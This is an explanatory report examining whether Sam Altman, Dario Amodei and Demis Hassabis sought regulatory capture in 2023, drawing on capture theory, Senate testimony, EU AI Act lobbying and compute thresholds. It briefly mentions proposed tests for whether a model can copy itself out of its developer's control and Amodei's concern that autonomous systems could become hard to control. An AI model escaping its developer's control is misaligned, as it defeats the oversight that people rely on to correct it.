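# What AI lab leaders said about regulation in 2023 and after

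## What is the capture charge, and what evidence would support it?

In 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies asked governments to regulate the technology they were building, and warned that it could cause human extinction. Critics, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused them of exaggerating the danger to win rules that would shut out competitors. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which a regulator or a set of rules comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public.

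Sam Altman ran OpenAI, whose main backer was Microsoft. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger model GPT-4 in March 2023. Dario Amodei ran Anthropic, which he and other former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021 and which released its first public model, Claude, also in March 2023. Demis Hassabis had co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab, Google DeepMind. All three companies built frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, but a rule that protected incumbents would not have benefited them equally. OpenAI had the product competitors were copying, Anthropic was a young challenger, and Hassabis ran a division of one of the world's richest companies.

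In November 2023 the British government hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The three leaders attended, and several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release.

### Stigler's truckers and Yandle's bootleggers

Economists usually trace capture theory to George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, in which he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in Stigler's article.

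Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, rules that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and help fixing prices. He thought industries usually prefer control of entry to cash, because firms have to share a subsidy with every newcomer it attracts. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since the board was created in 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking companies had fallen for decades while the freight they hauled grew immensely, and more than 5,000 applications for new certificates arrived each year.

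Trucking also gave Stigler a case that looks more like a safety rule. By the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, and railroads, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks, influenced some of the limits. Texas and Louisiana allowed only a 7,000-pound load on trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but 14,000 pounds on trucks that served just one. Stigler found looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads specialised in long hauls that trucks could not yet threaten, and where the highways were better. Better highways are a public-interest reason for looser limits, since heavy trucks damage poor roads. Stigler's data therefore fit a mixture of lobbying and ordinary concern for the roads.

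Stigler also saw limits on what big firms could get, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent. A law that spares small companies therefore does not refute his theory. An essay in ProMarket, the magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, defends his article's larger contribution but concedes that its famous line is too strong.

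The part of the theory that matters most for AI comes from Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Yandle had reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, expecting companies to welcome cheaper ones, but found that some feared losing the costly rules they already had. He explained this using Sunday closing laws, which Baptists support because they object to drink and bootleggers support because legal bars and liquor stores have to close for the day. Yandle thought such alliances did best where the public already shared a real concern, as it did about alcohol. His explanation holds even if the Baptists are sincere and right.

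A useful rule can also favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Big companies can bear the cost of proving to the US Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but the cost of complying led many smaller banks to exit the industry.

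### Walls against rivals, and weak rules for oneself

In arguments about AI, "capture" nearly always means Stigler's version, in which large firms back strict rules that newcomers cannot meet. Licensing is one example. It requires a developer to get government permission, which can be withdrawn, to build or release a model. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* that scholars now use the word more broadly. They define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, successful lobbying to weaken or prevent a rule also counts if it leaves the public worse off.

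The capture thesis is the claim that AI lab leaders inflated extinction risk to obtain rules that would burden rivals more than themselves. That strategy depends on the public being afraid, whereas an industry that wants weak rules has every reason to play danger down. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a "deny and delay" playbook of this second kind, with tobacco and fossil fuel companies as the standard cases. A company that quietly guts a safety bill may well be capturing policy in the broad sense, but its conduct does not confirm the capture thesis and usually counts against it.

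*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the usual reasons to expect either kind of capture in AI: the technology moves fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and lawmakers depend for expertise on the firms they would regulate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also opposes a central AI regulator, but it argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory moats in recent decades and have more often exploited rules that already existed.

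That sort of history settles little about three particular men, and the bar for proof should be high. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers diagnose capture from good stories and thin evidence. Their favourite example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, since the new commission could be made "of great use to the railroads". Generations of writers quoted the letter as proof that the railroads had captured the commission, but it shows only that one interested observer predicted they would. Carpenter and Moss also criticise an economist's inference about factory rules for cotton dust. Large textile firms stopped asking for changes once they complied, and the economist concluded that they valued the rules as a barrier to newcomers. Inertia or public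 support would explain the silence just as well.

New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes their definition, which requires that regulation turn from the public interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, adds that capture ranges from weak to strong and suggests measuring it against a statute's goals. That measure is hard to apply to AI in 2023, because the United States had no statute on frontier models.

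### What researchers have found about AI lobbying

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, in January and February 2024. They spoke with AI policy experts from government, academia and civil society, most of them American. They did not approach anyone who worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI. They asked the experts what the companies wanted from policy, showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy, and asked which were in use.

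Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it. One said that developers had not yet commercialised their products successfully, so they had no competitive advantage to protect. The other said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. But the first argument holds only until the products succeed commercially. The second applies to start-ups that want to train a frontier model from scratch, but not to rivals who adapt an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

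The experts named agenda-setting, or steering officials towards some problems and away from others, most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9. Wei and colleagues also cite press reports that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Some experts accepted that companies might sincerely want safety rules, but a former congressional staffer said a large company may want its existing practices written into law because this costs it nothing and forces competitors up to the same level.

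Most of the experts did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at that point. Wei and colleagues also name LeCun and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among those whose charges of capture seem to serve their own interests. The study is good evidence of what informed people worried about in early 2024, but because it records the opinions of a small sample of outsiders, it is much weaker evidence of what any chief executive intended.

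*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, reached similar findings. It sorted the AI industry's tactics into 27 mechanisms and identified 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which were Reuters reports from around the AI summits of 2023 to 2025. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 percent of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15 percent. None of the eleven recurring narratives it identified is a warning of catastrophe. The mechanisms do include minimising risks and posing as a guardian of safety without meaningful action, and the second of these is closest to what critics alleged in 2023. The coding required considerable judgement. Before discussion, the two annotators of each article had no mechanism in common for 35 of the 100 articles. Birhane, Angius and colleagues call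 the work descriptive, and it cannot show that any tactic changed a law.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examines who had access to the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people testified, and Leach finds that participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) study the written comments that anyone may send to a US federal agency. Across 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related dockets, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, after controlling for comment length. Tran and colleagues conclude that industry is unlikely to overwhelm regulators with information through comments alone. Because they counted citations in public comments, their study does not cover what companies tell regulators in private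 meetings.

### Four claims to test

The capture charge combines four claims, each of which could be true or false separately: that the leaders described the risk as greater than they believed it was, that the rules they asked for would burden their rivals more than themselves, that they pushed for such rules when real bills appeared, and that legislatures or regulators adopted those rules. Two other explanations compete with it. The warnings may have been sincere, or the firms may only have been lobbying for lighter rules.

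| Claim | If the capture thesis is true | If the warnings were sincere | If the firms only wanted lighter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| They overstated the risk | Private doubts behind public alarm; warnings that begin when rivals threaten | The same warnings in private, and from years when they had no product to protect | Talk of distant dangers that draws attention from present harms, or reassurance |
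| The rules would burden rivals more | Licences and fixed costs that the leaders can afford; limits on open-weight models | Duties that follow danger and reach the leaders' own models first | Voluntary pledges, self-testing, duties on users of AI instead of its developers |
| They pushed when bills appeared | Support for bills that hurt rivals, and resistance to exemptions for them | Support even for bills that cost them money or time | Opposition, delay, amendments that soften the bill |
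| The rules became law | Barriers to entry that trace back to the firms' own efforts | No firm prediction, since sincere people often lose | No law, or one that codifies what the firms already do |

The claim about overstatement is the hardest to test, because it concerns what three people believed. A warning can turn out to be wrong without being dishonest. The best available evidence of what they believed is old writings, internal messages and choices that required them to give something up.

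The text of a proposal is better evidence of who would bear the burden. That depends largely on the threshold, which is the level of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) or dangerous capability above which a rule applies. A threshold set above every existing model would first affect whoever builds the next big one, most likely one of the three companies. A licence requirement for anyone who releases an open-weight model would fall on their competitors. The capture thesis predicts an unequal burden, but, as with Peltzman's drug companies, a safety rule written in good faith would also produce one if it had high fixed costs.

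A company's response to actual bills is better evidence of its motives than its general statements about regulation, because supporting a bill can mean accepting new obligations. But a firm seeking protection from competitors would oppose a bill that burdened it more than its rivals, and a sincere firm might oppose a bill it thought badly drafted. The clauses a company tried to remove therefore matter more than whether it signed a letter for or against the bill.

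An attempt at capture succeeds only if the rules become law. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, influence that leads to no harmful outcome is not capture. The leaders could have tried and failed, in which case the accusation about their motives could still be true, but there would be no captured law. Adoption alone would not be enough to establish capture, for the reasons Carpenter and Moss give about the cotton dust rules.

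The same statement can fit all three explanations. Suppose a chief executive tells legislators that the most powerful models could cause a catastrophe and that the government should license them. The executive might believe it, might know that smaller rivals cannot pay for the lawyers a licence application needs, or might expect no licensing law to pass and prefer to spend the hearing on future catastrophe rather than on copyright or liability for today's products. In Yandle's account of Baptists and bootleggers, the sincere and self-interested supporters of a regulation are different people. The head of an AI company can be both, afraid of the technology and aware that the remedy would suit the firm, and may not know which motive led to the statement.

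## What did Altman and Amodei ask the Senate for in 2023?

Altman and Amodei both asked the US Senate to require safety tests on powerful models before release. Altman also asked for licences, which Amodei did not, and Amodei was much more worried about open-weight models. Both testified before the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, Altman on 16 May 2023 and Amodei on 25 July.

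### Altman's agency, and whom he would have spared

Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. The two differ greatly, because a government can refuse a licence, while registration only requires a company to declare its model. Altman also wanted companies to test such models internally and externally before release and to publish the results. He proposed that a broad group of experts keep the safety standards up to date and that governments cooperate on licensing across borders. He did not mention a new agency in his written request.

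Altman went further in the hearing room, partly in response to senators' questions. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, the South Carolina Republican Lindsey Graham compared AI models to nuclear power plants, which require a licence to build, and asked whether OpenAI's tools should need one too. Altman said the company had been calling for this. Graham then proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences, and Altman agreed. Later, John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three rules they would impose if they were king or queen for a day. Altman put the licensing agency first. His second rule was safety standards, with tests a model must pass before release, such as one for whether it can copy itself out of its developer's control. His third was independent audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency.

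Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she could not picture a licensing scheme for such a vast technology. Altman replied that he wanted one for the approach to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, and not for what models could do at the time. He said this might take a long time. Accounts of his testimony often leave out these limits.

Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked Altman what a law would cover. Altman said the easiest threshold to set was an amount of training compute, which would have to be lowered as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he described models that could manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour and models that could help create novel biological agents. He thought start-ups, individual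 researchers and open-source developers working below the threshold could continue under a different framework, though they might still need some rules.

The exchange most relevant to regulatory capture began when Senator Peter Welch of Vermont asked what could go wrong with an agency. In *Transcript*, the rush transcript published by Hendrix (2023), Altman gives two answers. An agency might slow American industry enough for China or someone else to overtake it, or it might impose a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. He said the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry who was testifying beside him, agreed and added regulatory capture as another risk. He feared rules that would achieve little except to "keep out the little players".

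Senators from both parties worried that regulation could benefit the companies it was meant to control. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said agencies usually end up captured by the interests they regulate, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chairman, warned that rules can help big companies get bigger. Everyone who attended would therefore have known that licensing could harm competition. Altman's remarks to Ossoff and Welch count against the idea that he asked for rules aimed at small rivals, but they are weak evidence of his motives, because a promise to spare start-ups is easy to make before anyone has drafted a bill.

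Altman's answer to Senator Cory Booker fits the capture thesis better. Booker asked whether it was dangerous for a few companies to control the technology, and Altman saw "benefits and danger" in it. With only a few leading developers, there would be fewer to monitor, but consumers needed enough of them to have a choice. He expected the number to stay small because frontier models cost so much to train, and he concluded that OpenAI and its competitors needed intense scrutiny. A chief executive who thinks a concentrated market is easier to supervise has at least one reason to accept rules that keep it concentrated. Hendrix records that Marcus was much less comfortable with the concentration and spoke of technocracy combined with oligarchy.

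Altman's exemption for existing models would also have benefited OpenAI, since GPT-4 would have needed no licence. Marcus proposed a tougher rule that could have applied to OpenAI's next release. He wanted a safety review, like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives drugs, before a company offers a product to 100 million people. Altman also rejected the six-month pause on training more powerful models that an open letter had called for that spring, though he said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months.

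Altman also addressed current products. He told senators that OpenAI claimed no immunity under Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. He supported labels on AI-generated images, a right for users to keep their data out of training, and independent audits of a model's accuracy. Near the end of the hearing, he said it was appropriate to have spent most of the time on current risks, and asked only that Congress also discuss later ones.

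Christina Montgomery, who testified as IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, opposed a new agency. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as in elections, and to rely on existing regulators. When asked about licences, she said some tools might need them, and when Booker pressed her later, she accepted that a specialised agency might be necessary. Her reluctance shows that not all large technology firms saw an advantage in a licensing agency. IBM sold AI to other businesses and was not competing with ChatGPT for consumers, so it had less to gain from barriers to building frontier models.

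On 22 May, six days after the hearing, Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post about systems far more capable than any that then existed. They thought the world would probably need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, a comparison Altman had already made to the Senate. It would inspect the largest projects, require audits and restrict how companies deployed their systems. They also wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits, and that existing systems posed risks comparable to those of other internet technologies. The post repeated both exemptions Altman had described to senators, for small developers and for OpenAI's own products.

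### Amodei's case for testing

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) grouped the risks of AI by when he expected them. The short-term risks, such as bias, privacy, copyright and misinformation, were already present or close. In the medium term, two to three years away, models might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse them for large-scale destruction, above all through biology. In the long term, systems that acted on their own could become hard to control and, at the extreme, might threaten humanity.

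Amodei called the long-term risks "at least potentially real" and said he had signed the statement on extinction. But he thought them too abstract to make policy about directly, and advised Congress to start with nearer dangers as practice. This fits poorly with the capture thesis, since he spent most of his testimony on biological weapons instead of extinction.

Amodei based his two-to-three-year forecast on extrapolation. By his figures, the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of algorithms was doubling every year. Multiplied together, these imply growth of roughly six- to twentyfold a year. He also described a six-month study in which Anthropic and biosecurity experts examined whether models could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that are missing from Google and textbooks.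 The models of 2023 could supply some, but incompletely and unreliably. He gave the results only in outline and offered senators private briefings, so the public could not check the evidence.

His three recommendations were meant to work together:

- **Secure the supply chain.** The United States should protect chipmaking equipment, chips and trained models from hostile states and other bad actors. Anthropic and other frontier developers should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards.
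- **Make models pass tests.** New and more powerful models should undergo safety tests at regular points during training and should have to pass them before release. National security risks would come first.
- **Pay for measurement.** The science of testing was in its infancy, so the government should fund it. Amodei suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, should oversee the process.

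Only the supply-chain measures were openly aimed at competitors, and those competitors were foreign. Amodei argued that the measures would give the United States enough of a lead to impose strict standards on its own companies. The testing rule would have applied to Anthropic too, and he warned that it might cause a "substantial slowdown" in AI development, which "may be a necessary outcome". He hoped it would instead make companies race to be the first able to release a powerful system safely. It is unusual for the head of a young company to offer to slow down, though a slowdown would hurt the company less if every competitor had to slow down too.

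NIST was also an unlikely choice for anyone who wanted a gatekeeper, since it measures things and has no power to license companies. In the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Amodei says he does not mind whether Congress creates a new agency or extends the powers of existing ones, as long as it acts fast. He also warns that without good measurement any regulator would be a rubber stamp. Still, a test that a model must pass before release works much like a licence, whichever body enforces it.

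The other two witnesses at Amodei's hearing asked for more than he did. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI at the University of Montreal, wanted licences for people and organisations. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted a national agency and a power to force unsafe systems off the market. Neither ran a frontier lab or had a frontier product to protect, but both reached conclusions similar to Altman's and Amodei's. We can't infer from this why Altman or Amodei wanted regulation.

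Two other exchanges matter for who would bear the cost. Blumenthal asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers, contrasting Anthropic's biosecurity experts with the graduate students another company had reportedly used. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, but he cared more that the tests could change as knowledge improved. Such a requirement would have made other companies pay for something Anthropic already did. Anthropic was a challenger, but it had a very rich shareholder in Google. Hawley asked about Google's investment, which the press had put at $300 million for at least 10 percent of the company, and Amodei said that sounded broadly correct.

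### What Amodei said about open-weight models

Amodei said little in writing about what were then usually called open source models. He warned that bad actors could repurpose such models if powerful enough ones became available. He also listed "uncontrolled release" beside cybertheft as a way for trained models to leave the country, which groups publishing a model's parameters with theft.

He was more careful in person. He told the subcommittee that open source was good for most sciences, and that small and medium-sized AI models carried some risks but were not seriously dangerous. He said even the largest open models released so far posed relatively limited risks, and he was not sure he objected to them. But he called continued growth in their size "a very dangerous path". Once anyone can download a model, the company that made it can no longer watch how people use it, block a user or change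 what the model will do. He wanted Congress to challenge the defenders of open release to solve that problem. He also disputed the term "open source", since the models that worried him came from large companies that spent tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training, not from small developers.

Meta was the clearest example. It had released Llama 2, its newest open-weight model, a week before the hearing, and Blumenthal and Hawley had already written to the company about the first Llama. Acting on Amodei's argument would have hurt a direct competitor, but he was right that nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. According to the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee, Bengio, who said he had championed open source throughout his career, went further and suggested that governments stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models.

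### Did the biology forecast come true?

Amodei stated his forecast with varying confidence. In writing, he saw a "substantial risk" that AI could fill in all the missing steps within two to three years if nobody put appropriate safeguards in place. He left out that condition in his opening statement at the hearing. Later he told Blumenthal that the biological risks were "likely" to come in that time, and he ended by urging Congress to prepare for 2025 or 2026, with some chance of 2024.

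The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. Those models date from the start of the period Amodei had named. In September 2026, about two months after that period ended, Anthropic published a safety report on its new model, *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*. The company treated the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, which covers non-novel weapons.

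These findings are compatible. A model may know the missing steps while a beginner still fails at the laboratory bench, and the models of September 2026 were more than a year newer than those in the trial. By Anthropic's assessment, Amodei was roughly right about what models could contribute. The trial does not support the stronger fear that AI would let many more people carry out an attack by 2025. Neither finding fully tests his written forecast, which assumed a lack of safeguards, because Anthropic had added safeguards before he testified. Amodei gave a near date, which makes a warning more useful politically but also exposes the speaker to being proved wrong. His warning has held up too well to count as evidence of deliberate exaggeration.

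### Whom would a threshold have bound?

Altman gave the Senate no number for his compute threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It did not require licences, but a licensing rule with the same threshold would have covered the same companies.

A common approximation puts training compute at six operations for every parameter and every token, a token being a short piece of text. Llama 2's largest version had 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens:

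6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations

That is about 120 times below the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released a year later, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 45 times as much as Llama 2 but still less than half the threshold. So a licence requirement at 10^26 would not have applied to either of these leading open-weight models, or to the many small companies that adapt such models, because adapting a model takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train it. The first companies to need a licence would have been those able to pay for a training run larger than Llama 3.1's, and Altman told Welch that the pressure should fall on such companies. Small developers would have been affected only later and indirectly, if Meta had passed the threshold and then been unable to publish its models.

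A fixed threshold becomes outdated, however. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A licensing law still using the 2023 figure would not have covered them. Altman had told Ossoff that the threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved. If regulators had halved it every year, to match the annual doubling in efficiency that Amodei described, it would have been 1.25 × 10^25 by October 2026, a third of what Llama 3.1 405B took. A company repeating that two-year-old training run would then have needed a licence for a model far behind the frontier. A compute threshold low enough to cover the leaders can therefore also cover open-weight developers who are well behind them.

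The capability threshold that Altman preferred avoids this problem but creates others, depending on the capability. One of his examples was a model that could help create a novel biological agent, and few models in 2023 could have given serious help with that. His other example, a model that can influence a person's beliefs, was much broader. Marcus had just told the same hearing about research suggesting that chatbots could already shift their users' opinions. Read literally, that threshold could have required licences for small open-weight models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

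Tests that a model must pass before release would have been harder on open-weight developers for another reason. A company that runs a model on its own servers can use filters, monitoring and user bans to help it pass, but an open-weight developer cannot rely on these because anyone who downloads the model can remove the safeguards. In his written testimony, Amodei also suggested that legislation could require tests for "all models", although his recommendation concerned new and more powerful ones. Read literally, this would have imposed a fixed cost on every small developer Altman had said he wanted to spare.

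## What did the leaders say about Europe, extinction and the capture charge in 2023?

On 24 May 2023, eight days after asking the US Senate for a licensing agency, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might have to leave the European Union. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act. The draft reserved its strictest duties, such as documentation and human oversight, for a category of high-risk systems, and Altman did not want OpenAI's models in that category.

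### Altman's remark about leaving Europe

Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, quotes Altman calling the Act "not inherently flawed". But Altman had "a lot" of criticisms of its wording, under which ChatGPT and GPT-4 might have counted as high-risk systems. He said OpenAI would try to comply, but "if we can't, we'll cease operating". He added that there were technical limits to what was possible.

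Altman was blunter with Reuters. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) quotes him as saying that the draft "would be overregulating" but that he had heard it was "going to get pulled back". Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, responded on 25 May that there was "no point in attempting blackmail", Malay Mail reported. The next day, Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had no plans to leave.

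"Blackmail" is too strong a word for Altman's full remark. He first said that OpenAI would try to comply, and a company that cannot comply with a law has to leave the market or break it. But the remark also put pressure on lawmakers, since he made it three weeks before the European Parliament voted on its text and expected the draft to soften. It was consistent with what he had told senators, because his licensing proposal would not have covered GPT-4, while the EU's high-risk category might have.

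### What OpenAI had asked Brussels to change

OpenAI had been raising the same objection in private for a year. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on records that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told European Commission officials they were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose AI as high-risk by default. A Commission source recalled that they did not say what good regulation would look like.

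That September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper. OpenAI argued in it that its language model GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, though customers could put it to high-risk uses. The paper asked for four changes:

- A provider of general-purpose AI would escape the high-risk duties if it ruled out high-risk uses, checked periodically for misuse and took reasonable steps against it. The draft denied this exemption to any provider with reason to expect misuse, which OpenAI thought would encourage companies not to look.
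- Parliament would drop a proposal to class AI as high-risk if its text could pass for human writing, and would rely on the Act's labelling rules instead.
- Companies could change a system to make it safer without a new official assessment, unless they had reason to think the change might do harm.
- In education and employment, the high-risk category would cover systems that make decisions about people, but not tools that help someone draft a job description or an exam question.

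The points about misuse and safety updates are reasonable, because a law should not penalise a company for looking for problems or fixing them quickly. But together, the requests would have reduced OpenAI's duties.

Parliament approved its text on 14 June 2023. The text created a separate category for "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, instead of classing general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It required their developers to assess risks, prevent illegal output and disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material. Parliament left out the proposal about text that could pass for human writing. OpenAI told TIME it had supported the new category.

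"They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety practices but rejected proposals to make them a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views in 2022, that the Act had changed substantially since then, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

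Chander was largely right about the outcome, but OpenAI may not have caused it. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on large providers. BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2022) shows that industry associations asked for more than OpenAI did in the same month, wanting general-purpose AI left out of the Act altogether. In October 2022, the US government told the EU that risk-management duties for all general-purpose AI providers would be "very burdensome" and sometimes impossible, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022).

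OpenAI tried to remove the high-risk duties for every provider that took precautions. An established company that wanted to keep newcomers out had reason to welcome those duties, because it could afford them more easily than a start-up could. But the exemption OpenAI proposed would have suited it better than some competitors. OpenAI wrote that it could supervise its customers because they reached GPT-3 through its own servers, where it could review sign-ups and block repeat abusers. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, so it might have struggled to show that it had taken reasonable steps against misuse.

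OpenAI stayed in Europe. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and companies can sign a voluntary code of practice as one way of meeting them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, among the signatories. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which concerns the most advanced models. Meta declined to sign, though the duties also apply to companies that did not sign. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, so signing is weak evidence of enthusiasm for the rules.

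Enforcement began a year later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 percent of global turnover. By November 2026, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

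The European episode is mainly relevant to the claim that the leaders pushed for rules against their rivals when real bills appeared, and it counts against that claim, at least for OpenAI. OpenAI lobbied for lighter duties, which was capture only in the broad sense, if it was capture at all.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May, four days after Altman's retraction, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." It contains no policy proposal, probability or date.

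More than 350 people had signed the statement by the time Roose (2023) covered it for the New York Times in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The academics included Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, who had left Google that spring. The executives included Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and the head of Stability AI, Emad Mostaque. The Center for AI Safety pointed out in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed.

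Some commentators saw the warning as advertising, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is powerful enough to be worth buying. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) recalls an earlier column in which Brian Merchant argued that, for someone in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying" served a marketing strategy. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called the organiser's funding opaque and wondered whether the campaign was linked to executives' calls for regulation. His suspicion is closer to the capture thesis, since capture requires a new law and marketing does not.

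Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quotes the technology journalist Natasha Lomas, who complained that the signatories asked for work on reducing risk instead of a pause in development. A pause would have set OpenAI back more than the statement did. The open letter that spring had proposed a six-month pause only on models more powerful than GPT-4, so competitors could have used the time to catch up.

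The suspicion has lasted. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and some people saw this as "fear marketing" ahead of the company's stock market listing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

One reply is that many signatories, including professors such as Bengio and Russell, had no stake in an AI lab, so the executives clearly did not invent the fear. But this does not show that the executives shared it. In Yandle's terms, the professors could have been the Baptists and the executives the bootleggers. Mostaque's signature is harder for the critics to explain, because Stability AI published open-weight image models, and rules against open release would have hurt the company.

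The better reply is that Altman had voiced the same fear before he had an AI company. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He was then running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and did not co-found OpenAI until that December. In the second part, he asked the US and all other governments to regulate the technology, which he thought would require a new agency. He wanted companies to show regulators periodically what their systems could do, and suggested that past a certain point the law might require them to work only on computers cut off from any network. He thanked Amodei in particular for reading drafts.

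Altman therefore did not invent the warning, or the request for an agency, in order to protect ChatGPT. But a critic could cite the line in his posts where he hoped regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", since most companies would put themselves in the second group. He also saw the commercial side early. *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) records his prediction in June 2015 that AI would probably end the world, but that some "great companies" would come first. In the same interview he said that if he were president he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research.

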